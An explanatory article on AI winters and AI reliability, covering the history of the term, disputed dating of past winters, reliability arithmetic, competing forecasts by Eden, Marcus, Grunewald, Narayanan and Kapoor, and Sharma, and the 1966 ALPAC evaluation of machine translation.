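# AI winters and whether AI is reliable enough for important work

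## What an AI winter is, and what reliability means

An AI winter is a lasting fall in both funding for artificial intelligence and interest in it, after the field fails to meet the expectations that attracted the money. Historians usually count two, one in the 1970s and one that began in the late 1980s. AI became prominent again in the 2010s with systems that learn from large amounts of data. Companies and governments have since invested enormous sums in it, and some observers expect a third winter.

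One argument for expecting an AI winter is that AI systems make too many mistakes to be trusted with work where mistakes have serious consequences, and most of the revenue would have to come from that work. If the systems cannot do it, the argument goes, they cannot earn back what investors have spent, and investors will stop funding them. Whether this is right depends on facts about past booms and present systems. It also depends on what "winter" and "reliable" mean, and people do not always use these words in the same way.

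### Where the term came from

Histories of the term "AI winter" usually begin with *The Dark Ages of AI* (1985), by McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues. It is the transcript of a panel at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's professional society in the United States. The meeting took place in Austin, Texas, during a boom in which startups were multiplying and large companies were hurrying to set up AI groups. The panel discussed the worry that the boom would end badly.

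Drew McDermott of Yale, who chaired the panel, opened by describing a worst case five years ahead. In it, the Strategic Computing Initiative, a large American military programme, collapses. Japan's Fifth Generation computer project makes no progress, and the Japanese government gets out of computing. The startups fail, the big companies lose interest, and nobody can get money for anything connected with AI, so researchers rename their projects. McDermott repeated the name that some people were already jokingly giving this scenario, the "AI Winter". He did not think the worst case likely, "nor even a milder version of it". The historian Thomas Haigh traces the phrase to "nuclear winter", the global cooling that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war (*How the AI Boom Went Bust*, Communications of the ACM, 2024).

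*AI Winter*, an encyclopedia entry (Umbrello, 2021), credits the term to Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank. It also repeats a description by Daniel Crevier, a Canadian AI researcher, of winter as a domino effect in which cynicism spreads from researchers to the press and then to funding bodies, and serious research stops. An archived web article, also titled *AI winter*, gives this description right after mentioning the 1984 meeting, so readers could easily mistake it for the panel's own words. The description does not appear in the transcript, and Minsky was not on the panel.

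Schank rejected one of the links outright, calling the press "completely and utterly irrelevant". He was frightened of big business. Xerox, Texas Instruments, Exxon and others had set up AI groups, often with people who had only read a book on the subject. He expected those groups to produce less than their companies wanted. The companies' presidents would then complain to people at the level of the Secretary of Defense that they had spent millions and had nothing to show for it. Schank allowed that AI might well deliver in the end, but years later than anyone had planned. Crevier traces the start of a winter to the mood of researchers, while Schank traces it to customers who did not get what they paid for, which is much closer to the present argument about errors.

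John McDermott of Carnegie-Mellon doubted that disappointment would end support for AI. For example, he said, some buyers may believe that a successful AI system never makes mistakes. But an expert system (a program that applies hand-written rules taken from human specialists) could at best perform as well as the specialists, who make mistakes too. He thought buyers who discovered this would be better informed, and saw no reason for them to withdraw their support as long as a fair share of the systems proved helpful. A member of the audience was more concerned. He said much of the big money was coming from companies that trained their staff with a book and a tutorial and had high expectations of the software.

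### When the winters were

Writers roughly agree on when the AI winters began but much less on when they ended. Haigh does not accept that the earlier one happened. The table lists the competing dates.

| Years | What the dates mark |
|---|---|
| 1974–1980 | The first winter, as usually dated; Haigh disputes it |
| 1984 | The AAAI panel discusses an "AI Winter" |
| 1987–1993 | The second winter, on the shorter dating |
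| 1987–2000 | The second winter, on a longer dating |
| Late 1980s to about 2010 | The second winter as Haigh describes it, "a two-decade slump" |

In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), Haigh argues that the field of AI grew during the supposed first winter. The AI special interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the computer scientists' society, had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, when the winter should have been at its worst, it had 3,500. Membership of the ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became more common in print through the decade.

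This is good evidence about interest in AI but weaker evidence about money, because a field can gain members while its largest laboratories lose their grants. Haigh accepts that any American slowdown would have hurt most at the few famous sites whose researchers later wrote the memoirs. The 1970s may therefore qualify as a winter if the definition requires only lost grants at leading laboratories, but not if it also requires a fall in interest.

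The evidence for the later winter is stronger. Haigh's account in Communications of the ACM shows that by 2010, English-language texts mentioned AI less than a third as often as at the peak, and the rate was still dropping. But the slump was partly regional, since AI funding and publications in South Korea rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

### How large a fall counts

An AI winter is commonly defined as a period when funding for AI and interest in it decline, but this definition doesn't specify how large the decline must be, how long it must last, or where it must happen. A bad year for grants and a run of negative newspaper articles might therefore count as a winter, and anyone who predicted one could claim to have been right.

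Erich Grunewald, an AI governance researcher who thinks a winter before 2030 is unlikely, counts a period as an AI winter only if annual global investment in AI drops by at least 50%. He holds that a loss of excitement is never enough without a loss of funding. His definition is clear enough that two people who disagree about the future could bet on it and know afterwards who won.

The 50% threshold also has weaknesses. A 40% fall that lasted ten years would do the field more harm than a 50% fall that reversed after one, but only the second would meet the threshold. A world total could hide a collapse in one country. The threshold ignores the cause of a fall, so a war or a general depression could trigger it while AI systems were working well. A 50% fall is also less severe than it sounds in a field that grows very fast. If investment has doubled in a year, the fall only returns it to its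 level a year earlier.

At the 1984 panel, Ron Ohlander, who spoke for DARPA, the American military's research agency, described several outcomes short of collapse. One was a shakeout, in which weaker companies fail and the rest survive. Another was a retrenchment to the state of affairs four or five years earlier. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University expected an "AI dusk", with the bubble somewhat smaller and less fragile. By Grunewald's measure, Ohlander's retrenchment would be a winter if spending had at least doubled over those four or five years, though many people in the field might call it a correction. The 50% figure works best as a gauge of the funding half of the definition. It doesn't show whether the fall lasts, whether interest falls too, or whether disappointment with AI caused it.

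### A winter is not a market crash

Here, a market crash means a steep fall in the share prices of AI companies, and investment means money that goes into new research, chips, buildings and staff. A share price is what one investor pays another for part of an existing company, so it can halve in a month without any laboratory losing a researcher.

A crash can cause a winter because companies that fund their research by selling shares, or by borrowing on the strength of them, may no longer be able to. A company with large profits from another business can keep spending through a crash if it still believes in the technology. A winter can also start without a crash. In the 1960s, as Haigh explains in an earlier piece in Communications of the ACM, AI depended largely on military money and had little to sell. Officials could therefore cut its funding without any share price moving.

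Neither event proves that the technology has failed. *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM, 2024), a third article by Haigh, is subtitled "After people stopped caring, artificial intelligence got more interesting." The work that led to today's deep learning, in which large networks of simulated neurons learn from examples, began in the 1980s and continued through the slump under other names, such as machine learning and pattern recognition. DARPA ended its self-driving land vehicle project at the end of 1987, but research it had funded at Carnegie Mellon became a foundation for later work. A winter shows that funders have stopped believing in a technology or are no longer willing to wait for it, and they can be wrong about that, as they can in a boom.

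### Capability and reliability

Capability is what a system can do at least some of the time. Reliability is how consistently it does what people expect across repeated runs, different cases and changed conditions. A single success is enough to show a capability, but it is very little evidence of reliability.

A program can do well in a demonstration, where the presenter chooses the questions, and still fail when customers ask their own. A famous example is SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd presented in 1971 as a student at MIT. The program answered typed English questions about a simulated table covered with blocks. It could work out what pronouns referred to, point out ambiguities and explain its own actions, and textbooks reprinted its conversation with Winograd for decades. Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM that Winograd later said he had scripted the conversation carefully and that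 the program was never robust enough to work reliably, even within its little world of blocks.

A pocket calculator, by contrast, can do very little, but people readily trust it with their accounts. Some companies in the 1980s deliberately aimed for limited but reliable systems. A businessman in the audience at McDermott and colleagues' panel said his firm's four-person AI group would pick applications with "some incremental value" rather than try for a huge success.

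The error rate is the share of attempts at a task that fail. Engineers often count reliability in "nines", so 99% success is two nines, 99.9% is three, and each further nine cuts the error rate to a tenth. The last column of the table is based on a hypothetical office that gives a system 200 tasks a day.

| Success rate | Nines | Errors per 10,000 tasks | Errors at 200 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
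| 90% | One | 1,000 | 20 a day |
| 99% | Two | 100 | 2 a day |
| 99.9% | Three | 10 | 1 every 5 days |
| 99.99% | Four | 1 | 1 every 50 days |

Over 10,000 tasks, raising reliability from 90% to 99% prevents 900 errors, while raising it from 99.9% to 99.99% prevents nine. Whether preventing those nine is worth the effort depends on how much harm each one would do.

High reliability is also hard to demonstrate. If a system fails with probability *p* on each task, and the tasks are independent, the chance that it completes *n* tasks without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. To be 95% confident that a system fails on no more than 1 in 100 tasks, a tester therefore needs about 300 tasks in a row without a failure. For 1 in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000. The test tasks must also resemble the ones the system will be used for.

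A count of nines also means little unless the task is specified. A translation program that gets 99% of words right has two nines per word, but it makes about three errors on a 300-word page. If the errors fall at random, only about one page in twenty has no errors.

How predictable a system's errors are can matter more in practice than its average accuracy. Suppose two systems each process 99% of insurance forms correctly. One fails on forms at random, while the other fails on all handwritten forms and no others. The second is far easier to use, because a clerk can take the handwritten forms and leave the rest to the machine. With the first, somebody has to check every form or accept the errors.

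### Important work

Important work here means work in which an error does serious harm and is hard to notice or undo. The potential for harm is not enough by itself. A fault in a program could cost a company a fortune after release, but if a routine test exposes it beforehand, the company loses only a few minutes. A payment to the wrong account is easy to notice but may be impossible to recover. A wrong figure in the middle of a long financial report may go unnoticed for months while people act on it.

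Importance in this sense has little to do with difficulty or prestige. A system that looks for proofs of hard theorems may still be very useful if it fails nine times in ten, as long as a computer can check each candidate proof line by line, because the failures waste only computing time. Copying a drug dose from one record to another is much simpler, but a hospital that copied 10,000 doses with 99% accuracy would have 100 wrong ones in its files, with nothing on the page to show which they were.

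## Three views on whether unreliable AI leads to a winter

A marketing department may accept a system that gets one sentence in a hundred wrong, but a hospital copying drug doses would not. People who disagree about whether an AI winter is coming disagree partly about how much of the economy needs the hospital's level of accuracy.

William Eden and Gary Marcus think errors will keep AI out of the most valuable work, and that investors will then give up on it. Erich Grunewald, who proposed the 50% measure of a winter, thinks AI becomes reliable at one task after another, quickly enough to keep investors interested. Others expect something milder than a winter. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI will work but spread slowly, while the investor Ruchir Sharma expects a crash from which the economy would recover.

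### The case for a winter

In a long Twitter thread in early 2023, Eden explained why he did not worry about the dangers of advanced AI. A large part of his answer was that he saw a bubble and expected another winter. Premises 1 to 4 are his claims, and the argument also needs premise 5 to get from poor profits to a winter.

1. AI systems are too unreliable and too inscrutable for important work.
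2. They will not get much better, because the growth in computing power behind their progress is running out.
3. The parts of the economy that can use answers that are only 99% correct hold little of its value.
4. AI products will therefore earn too little to meet investors' expectations.
5. Investors who lose money this way will cut funding for the whole field and keep it low for years.

Eden supports premise 1 by arguing that three or four nines of reliability are far harder to reach than one or two. His example was the driverless car, which by 2023 had been expected soon for over a decade. Keeping a car between cones in an open desert is a toy problem. On a busy city street, the car meets situations that nobody specified in advance and other drivers whose intentions are uncertain. Inscrutability makes unreliability worse, because nobody can easily find out why a large neural network gave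 a particular answer. A user who knows that one answer in a hundred is wrong therefore cannot tell which one, and it is hard to hold anyone accountable for the mistake.

To support premise 2, he pointed to hardware. AI had improved largely because developers trained bigger models with more computing power, and he thought this could not continue. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, looked weak to him. He expected the world's supply of computing power to grow at most a hundredfold, which would probably be too little to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a person at almost everything. A war over Taiwan could also interrupt the fragile supply of chips.

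This reasoning has a gap, because a system could fall far short of AGI and still copy drug doses without a mistake. Premise 2 has to show that errors in valuable work will stay too frequent. A shortage of computing power would show this only if computing power is the main thing that reduces errors.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Eden argued that the areas of the economy that can tolerate answers that are 99% correct are not the ones that create or capture most of the value. He thought AI was suited to cheap, low-risk, unimportant work. Checking his claim about value would require sorting the economy's work by the error rate it tolerates and adding up the revenue in each group. The error rate a task can tolerate also depends on how people organise it. A law firm cannot file a brief that cites an invented case, but it can start from a draft that cites one if a lawyer checks every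 citation before filing.

Eden supported premise 4 by pointing to costs rather than errors. The hosts of a podcast had estimated that a ChatGPT query cost about ten times as much as a Google search, and analysts he had talked to put the ratio at three to five. He argued that a 10% improvement is enough to win customers in a business like web search, so a product that costs several times as much has no chance.

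In *What If Generative AI Turned Out to be a Dud?* (August 2023), Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, reached a similar conclusion by looking at the customers of generative AI, which are systems that produce text, images or code. He wrote that he had been complaining for 22 years about hallucinations, falsehoods that such systems present as fact, while others kept promising that a solution was near.

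Marcus thought programmers would remain happy customers because they have the training to find and fix the errors. He expected marketers who need large amounts of mediocre copy to stay too, along with students, who have little money. Other buyers might quickly become discouraged. Friends of his had tried ChatGPT for academic research and been disappointed, and a judge had severely criticised a lawyer who relied on it. AI companies were valued on the assumption that their markets would be worth a trillion dollars, but their revenue was rumoured to be in the hundreds of millions. Marcus allowed that revenue might grow a thousandfold but called the idea highly speculative. He thought generative AI would probably never make a trillion dollars a year if nobody could fix hallucinations.

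Marcus's account explains why premise 3 would hold. The customers who tolerate errors are those who can catch them easily, and in 2023 he saw few such customers with much money apart from programmers. The argument would therefore weaken considerably if the market for programming turned out to be very large, or if other professions learned to check AI output as easily as programmers do.

Marcus has also defended a version of premise 2. When he first suggested that deep learning was hitting a wall, Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made fun of him. In Fortune (2025), he wrote that leaks from the industry since November 2024 had given the first signs of such a wall. He limited this claim to "pure scaling", which means adding data and computing power to the same kind of model. Developers can also improve models by other means, so a wall for pure scaling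 would not show that errors had stopped falling.

In *GenAI's day of reckoning may have come*, Marcus (2025) expected language models to outlast the boom but become almost free, because rival companies had much the same technology and were cutting prices. They might amount to an industry of $30 billion or $40 billion that cost two or three times as much to run. Large companies would use them cautiously, for fear of errors. Marcus added that a different kind of AI, more closely linked to the older tradition of explicit rules and symbols, might one day be worth a trillion dollars a year. He thus forecast a bust in one approach to AI. It would become an AI winter if investors left the field altogether, but not if they moved quickly to the more reliable kind he hopes for.

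On 13 November 2026, as the shares of several AI companies fell, Marcus declared that the bubble seemed to be popping. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026), he conceded that high valuations had lasted much longer than he expected. He also acknowledged an argument that the systems are becoming more reliable, but replied that they may not improve fast enough to justify the trillions of dollars invested. This reply turns Premise 2 into a claim about how fast reliability improves, which is easier to defend, but nobody can test it unless it specifies a date and a sum of money.

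Much of the 2026 post is about finance. Competitors undercut one another, training new models becomes more expensive, and many companies depend on money from the chipmaker Nvidia. These pressures could ruin even an AI company whose product never made a mistake. If five firms sold equally flawless systems, competition would still push the price down towards the cost of running them. A bust with these causes would confirm Marcus's forecast, but it would not be evidence that errors caused it.

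Marcus makes the connection to errors more directly in *Turns out Generative AI was a scam*. He finds it unsurprising that most businesses have struggled to get a return on their spending, given how unreliable the technology is. But returns could also be poor because businesses have not yet learned to use a tool that works well.

*AI's Reliability Gap*, an essay from 2026, offers better evidence for premise 1 than Eden or Marcus had in 2023. One test it reviews, TaxBench, uses questions and documents from real tax clients. The best model got about 78% of the tasks right on a single attempt, but only about 29% right on all five attempts. The essay argues that AI will probably remain unreliable for a long time, though it acknowledges that there is little evidence about this yet. It still predicts that the benefits of AI will eventually appear in productivity statistics. So a person can accept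 premise 1, and much of premise 2, without predicting a winter.

### The case that reliability arrives task by task

Grunewald replied to Eden in the spring of 2023. He wrote that a winter would more or less put him out of a job, but that he would be relieved to see one because he thinks humanity is unprepared for very powerful AI. His reply contains four claims.

6. People judge AI by its newest abilities, which are always shaky. On any given task, later systems usually make fewer errors than earlier ones.
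7. Many complex and valuable tasks are not dangerous to get wrong, and people will use AI for them before it is highly reliable.
8. The cost of running AI systems keeps falling, so popular products will become profitable.
9. Investors stay with a technology that produces good results.

Premise 6 describes a bias in what people notice. People pay attention to tasks that AI systems have only just begun to manage, and that they still manage only some of the time. Tasks the systems learned a few years ago no longer attract attention. John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, complained that once something works, nobody calls it AI any more. Anyone who follows AI through the news will therefore find it unreliable every year, even if it becomes more reliable at every task over time.

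Grunewald illustrated this by sorting short lists of single-digit numbers. Two years earlier, a researcher who uses the name janus had tried the same task on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020. Even with 32 worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 correctly sorted only 10 of 50 lists of five numbers and none of 50 lists of ten. With a prompt that resembled computer code, it sorted 38 of 50 five-number lists and 2 of 50 ten-number lists. Grunewald gave ChatGPT five lists of ten numbers, and it sorted all five correctly. He then asked it to sort five such lists at once, and it got four right.

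That is a large improvement in two years, but five successes are weak evidence of reliability. A system that failed on 45% of lists would still get five in a row right about one time in twenty. Sorting is also an odd example for a debate about revenue, since ordinary software has done it perfectly for decades. Grunewald himself says that people want AI for complicated tasks because conventional programs already handle the simple ones.

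Premise 6 also doesn't specify which abilities investors have paid for. Suppose investors value a company on the expectation that its system will soon do the work of lawyers. Learning that the system has become excellent at summarising e-mails will do little to reassure them. If investors shift their expectations to the newest and least reliable abilities as fast as the older ones become dependable, they can be disappointed at every stage even though the systems keep improving.

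Driverless cars were Eden's best example, and Grunewald explained them by treating driving as many subtasks. A driver has to read signs, judge distances, give way, cope with roadworks and much else, and failure at any one of these can ruin the trip. The table shows how quickly small error rates add up for a hypothetical job in which every subtask must succeed and failures are independent.

| Success rate on each subtask | 10 subtasks all succeed | 50 subtasks all succeed | 100 subtasks all succeed |
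|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% |

Grunewald also supposed that a few subtasks are far harder than the rest, so that the last tenth takes more work than the first nine tenths. A driverless car would then seem almost ready for years before it was ready. He accepted that other complicated jobs may have the same structure, and counted this as a minor reason to expect a winter.

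He had two reasons for calling it minor. First, investment in driverless cars did not seem to have collapsed, even though the cars had clearly fallen short of expectations, so investment in AI might also level off instead of falling. Second, cars are unusual because a mistake can kill. Language models faced no comparable safety regulation in 2023, and people were eager to use them despite their faults.

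Premise 7 contradicts premise 3 almost exactly. Both men agreed that AI was ready for tasks in which accidents do little harm, but Eden thought such tasks were worth little in total, while Grunewald thought there were a great many of them. Part of the difficulty is that much important work is not safety-critical. In the discussion that followed Grunewald's reply, one participant counted a legal case as safety-critical if it could end in a death sentence but not if it concerned a traffic ticket. A contract or a divorce settlement lies between the two. A mistake in one won't kill anyone, but a client may lose a house because of it, and it may go unnoticed for years. Premise 7 is most convincing for tasks like brainstorming and first drafts, and Grunewald does not establish how far it applies to work like contracts and settlements.

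He started from an outside estimate that the hardware behind ChatGPT cost $700,000 a day to run. Assuming 13 million users, this was about $1.60 per user per month, against a subscription price of $20. The computing power a dollar buys was doubling about every 2.1 years. At that pace, he estimated, even a chatbot that cost three to five times as much as a search engine would match the search engine's cost in roughly three to six years. He expected ChatGPT and many similar products to be profitable within one or two years, if they were not already.

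The comparison with the subscription price only works for people who subscribe. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) says that hundreds of millions of people use such chatbots, but far fewer reportedly pay for an advanced version. Grunewald's calculation also leaves out the cost of developing new models. One recent family of models reportedly cost $10 billion to develop, according to Marcus. A company can therefore make money on every paying customer and still lose money overall while competition forces it to keep building better models.

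Grunewald put the chance of an AI winter by 2030 at 5%, but acknowledged that the estimate was only as robust as a blog post could make it. If a winter did come, he thought the most likely causes were that larger models stopped being better, developers ran out of good data, or models could not handle situations unlike their training data. The last of these is a form of unreliability, so on this point his view is closer to Eden's than their forecasts suggest. But he thought funding might hold up even if models had this limitation, since familiar situations cover a lot of economically useful work. He considered laws, wars, spectacular accidents and deep recessions less likely causes.

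The 5% looks low for the event he defined. By his own figures, corporate investment in AI seems to have dropped by 49% from 2014 to 2015, which almost meets his definition, but writers do not usually count that year as a winter. The field was much smaller then, so a few large deals could change the total substantially. Still, the drop shows that investment can fall by about half without any loss of faith in the technology. The 5% is easier to defend as the chance of a narrower event, a lasting winter that follows from disappointment with AI.

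### Slow adoption, or a crash without a winter

Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of what Eden says about reliability but draw a different conclusion. They make their case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades to do it. Premises 10 and 11 are theirs. Premise 12 is Sharma's, and if premise 13 holds, the crash he describes would not turn into a winter.

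10. A technology such as AI changes the economy over decades, because people must first build products with it and reorganise their work around them.
11. Adoption is slowest in important work, where the cost of errors limits how fast anyone can test and improve a system.
12. The AI boom is a bubble, and its bursting would do severe but temporary damage.
13. AI has real uses, so after a burst investment would continue at a slower pace.

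The essay separates several stages that people often treat as one. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, individuals and firms adopt the products, and organisations and laws gradually adapt. Narayanan illustrates these stages with programming in a presentation for the World Bank, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*. Language models are the method and an AI code editor is the product. In early adoption, individuals make simple apps with the editor, and a later stage might bring software made to fit each person. A sudden advance in methods does not make the later stages equally fast.

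The main historical example for this view is electricity. Nearly forty years passed between Thomas Edison's first central power station and a visible effect on productivity. Factory owners who installed electric power gained little until they redesigned the whole factory around the production line. They also had to change how they hired, trained and managed workers. A similar delay seems possible with AI. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but most used it rarely, and total use came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

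The argument addresses errors in premise 11. The authors compare AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and other games by playing against itself, with the driverless car. Both improve through a loop in which the system acts and its developers collect data from the result and use the data to improve the next version. AlphaZero could repeat this loop at full speed because losing a game does no harm, and it surpassed every human player within hours. A driverless car has to make its mistakes on real roads, so developers could widen its trials only a little at a time, and the same process took over two decades. The authors call the result a "capability-reliability gap", and they see it in milder form in AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking travel for a user.

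This account explains better than Eden's why the last nines of reliability are hard to reach. A system needs experience of important work to become reliable at it, but nobody will let it do much important work until it is reliable. The problem slows progress but doesn't stop it, because careful trials produce some experience.

Testing a tool beforehand is an imperfect substitute for experience with it. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Doctors do that when they suspect sepsis, so the test data contained part of the answer. Narayanan and Kapoor also reviewed about fifty uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting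 who will commit a crime. Most used statistical methods that are decades old. They think safety is a major reason, since simple models are easier to check.

Their argument is about the pace of economic change, not whether investors will get their money back. Grunewald guessed that investors in AI generally want a return in less than ten years. If the benefits take forty years, a technology that works well could still run out of funding before they arrive. But a company can sell many dynamos before anyone sees an effect on productivity, so slow benefits need not mean slow revenue.

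A more worrying point for investors in the slow-adoption view is that the value of a task tends to fall sharply when people automate it. AI could take over a large amount of work and earn its makers much less than employers used to pay in wages for it. This outcome is similar to Marcus's prediction that language models will cost almost nothing, but it would result from AI succeeding at the work.

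There is also evidence that slow adoption does not explain everything. Programmers have already spent years fitting AI into their work, so if reorganisation were the only obstacle, they should be well ahead of other professions. *AI's Reliability Gap* cites a study of 100,000 software developers by Demirer, Yang and Musolff (2026), which found that AI agents increased coding activity by as much as 180% but product releases by only 30%, with no noticeable effect on how much people used the resulting apps. The essay blames unreliability for much of the difference, though other explanations are possible, since a company also needs ideas, approvals and customers.

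Narayanan and Kapoor have kept to their position in 2026. Their essays this year include one from June on why AI has not replaced software engineers and won't, and one from August on why AI agents cannot yet do open-ended research. In May, they replied to the journalist Derek Thompson in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter they named after their earlier essay. Thompson had agreed with them about jobs, because American unemployment was below 5% and employment was still rising even in occupations that seemed easy to automate, but he considered the dangers of AI abnormal. These labour statistics fit the slow-adoption view, but they would look much the same if AI were too unreliable to replace anyone.

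Sharma, chairman of the investment firm Rockefeller International, bases his view on the financial markets. Business Today's *'The most hated bubble in history'* (2025) reports that he thinks AI shows all four of his signs of a bubble, including soaring valuations, a rush of investment and rising debt. In April 2026 he told the Indian Express that the whole world had a "monomaniacal focus" on AI, and he compared the boom with the dot-com bubble of the late 1990s (Business Today, 2026). In Foreign Affairs he argued that if the bubble burst, the damage would be severe but temporary.

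Sharma argues that so much depends on AI because people expect it to raise productivity, particularly in the United States, and therefore treat it as a cure for many economic threats (Ma, 2025, *AI is becoming the 'magic fix' as America places 'one big bet'*). A country that relies on a single hope will suffer badly if that hope fails or comes late, whatever the reason. His argument therefore applies equally whether AI makes too many errors, spreads too slowly or is merely overpriced.

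The World Economic Forum (2026) describes what might happen if the AI bubble burst. In its scenario, American growth dips at first as companies cut back on AI. Large firms concentrate on using the systems they already have, and investment continues more slowly than during the bubble. The Forum expects limited damage because AI has real value. Chatham House is more worried about the effects on the United States. It thinks venture investors could lose faith in consumer AI companies because recent technical breakthroughs have not yet made these companies financially sustainable.

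Even Altman, who heads a leading AI company, has described the boom in terms that fit premises 12 and 13. He told reporters in August 2025 that in a bubble "smart people get overexcited about a kernel of truth" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *‘It’s almost tragic’*). British railways are an older example of such a bubble. Their share prices fell by about 60% between 1845 and 1850, but the railways went on to transform the country.

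A precedent like this supports the claim that a technology can outlive a bubble. It gives weaker support to the claim that investment would continue, because finished railway lines can carry passengers for decades without much further research, while AI companies have to keep spending on new models to stay competitive. A shortage of money would hurt them much sooner.

### Where the views part

History matters to all of these arguments because premise 5 is a claim about how investors behave. If earlier funders left because AI programs made too many mistakes, Eden has a precedent. Grunewald thinks they left because AI failed to produce impressive results of any kind, and that today's systems are in a much stronger position. Haigh's doubts about the first winter complicate both readings, and some funders may have left for reasons that had little to do with how well the programs worked.

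The clash between premises 3 and 7 is about the reliability threshold, the highest error rate at which a system is still worth using for a given task. A low threshold across most well-paid work would favour Eden. Human review makes a higher error rate acceptable but adds a cost. *AI's Reliability Gap* cites a survey of 81,000 people by the AI company Anthropic, in which the most common worry about AI was unreliability, including the complaint that checking the output defeated the purpose of using it. The value of AI's work depends on how much of it people can check for less than the cost of doing it themselves.

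Premises 2 and 6 imply opposite predictions about errors. A fair test would give the same tasks to several generations of models, with many attempts at each. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that evidence was mounting that AI agents can work on certain kinds of task for very long periods without getting stuck. This is a striking gain in capability, and it counts against the idea that progress had stopped. But it doesn't show how often the finished work contains a mistake, so it can't settle which prediction is right.

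Poor results in practice are harder to interpret, since both unreliable AI and slow adoption would produce them. The most informative cases are organisations that have used AI for years and rearranged their work around it. If their results are good, other organisations probably need more time. If finding and correcting errors still uses up most of their gains, time alone will not help, and Eden's premise 1 becomes much more plausible.

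Investors may act before anyone has settled these points. Marcus saw the falling share prices of November 2026 as a sign that investors had finally understood the economics of generative AI. In Sharma's view, companies could keep building and using the technology through a crash. The two views differ on whether spending on research, chips and data centres would fall along with share prices, and for how long.

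## Did unreliability cause the cuts of 1966 to 1974?

The first winter is the earliest possible precedent for Eden's forecast. Accounts of it usually mention four setbacks. Most American funding for machine translation ended after a critical report in 1966, and a military speech programme ended in the 1970s without a successor. In Britain, a hostile report in 1973 damaged the field's standing. Congress also tied American military research money to military needs. The decision-makers had different complaints, and no one had systematically counted errors except in translation and speech.

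### Machine translation

On 7 January 1954, reporters went to IBM's headquarters in New York to watch a computer translate Russian into English. Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, explains that IBM and Georgetown University had given the program a dictionary of just 250 word stems and endings, along with six rules. Each dictionary entry carried numerical codes that triggered the rules. For example, the Russian stem *ugl-* can mean "coal" or "angle". Its code made the program check the ending that followed, and if this was *-a*, the program printed "angle".

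The method worked because the designers knew in advance which sentences the program would receive. The Russian preposition *k* has many translations, but the dictionary listed only "to" and "for". IBM reported more than sixty sentences in its press release, most of them about organic chemistry. Paul Garvin, the project's linguist, later published 49. In *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, Hutchins found no more than twelve in the press coverage of the time, and wondered whether the organisers had cut the demonstration short.

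Leon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, admitted that the machine could not yet translate a whole book. But he forecast that computers might be translating in important fields within "five, perhaps three, years". According to one newspaper, he expected 100 rules to be enough for 20,000 words.

Ten years later, the three main sponsors of the research were the Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Science Foundation. They wanted independent advice, so the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC, under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. The committee decided that the agencies had mostly been paying for a practical result, so it compared the machines with human translators. The table gives the main findings from ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966).

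| Measure | Human translation | Uncorrected machine output | Machine output corrected by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average intelligibility, out of 9 | 7.4 to 8.3 | 4.7 to 5.7 | Not rated |
| Comprehension of physics texts | Baseline | 29% lower | 13% lower |
| Reading speed, physics texts | Baseline | 21% slower | 11% slower |
| Cost per 1,000 Russian words | $22 to $40 | About $8 | $36 |

The intelligibility scores come from an experiment by John Carroll, a Harvard psychologist on the committee. He had 36 people rate sentences from three human and three machine translations of a Russian book about thinking machines. Half of the raters could read Russian, and the table gives the scores from the half who could not. A score of 9 meant that a sentence was perfectly clear, and a 5 meant that a reader could grasp the general idea "only after considerable study".

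Every human translation had a clearly higher average score than every machine translation, but some machine-translated sentences scored higher than some human-translated ones. A reader could not assume that every machine-translated sentence was equally bad. The committee found most uncorrected output decipherable but "sometimes misleading and sometimes wrong", and a reader who knew no Russian had little way of telling when. In a separate study, IBM found that editors made between 14 and 36 corrections per 100 words in four machine-translated articles, although the highest count came from an article full of formulas.

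Uncorrected output was cheap, so ALPAC worked out when it would save money. Suppose human and machine translation cost *C*ₕ and *C*ₘ per 1,000 words, and a reader needs *T*ₕ and *T*ₘ hours to read them. If an hour of a reader's time costs *W* and there are *N* readers, the saving is

*S* = *C*ₕ − *C*ₘ − *WN*(*T*ₘ − *T*ₕ).

The committee compared the cheapest human translation service, at $21.60 per 1,000 words, with machine translation, at $7.63. Machine output took twice as long to read, 0.16 hours instead of 0.08, and a reader's hour cost $10. The machine therefore saved $13.97 on translation but added 80 cents in reading time for each reader, so it was more expensive overall with 18 or more readers. One agency distributed 175 copies of most of its translations. If each copy had one reader, the calculation gives a loss of about $126 per 1,000 words.

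This calculation probably understates the cost of errors because it counts only the cost of slow reading. A reader who misunderstood a sentence and acted on it could lose far more than 80 cents.

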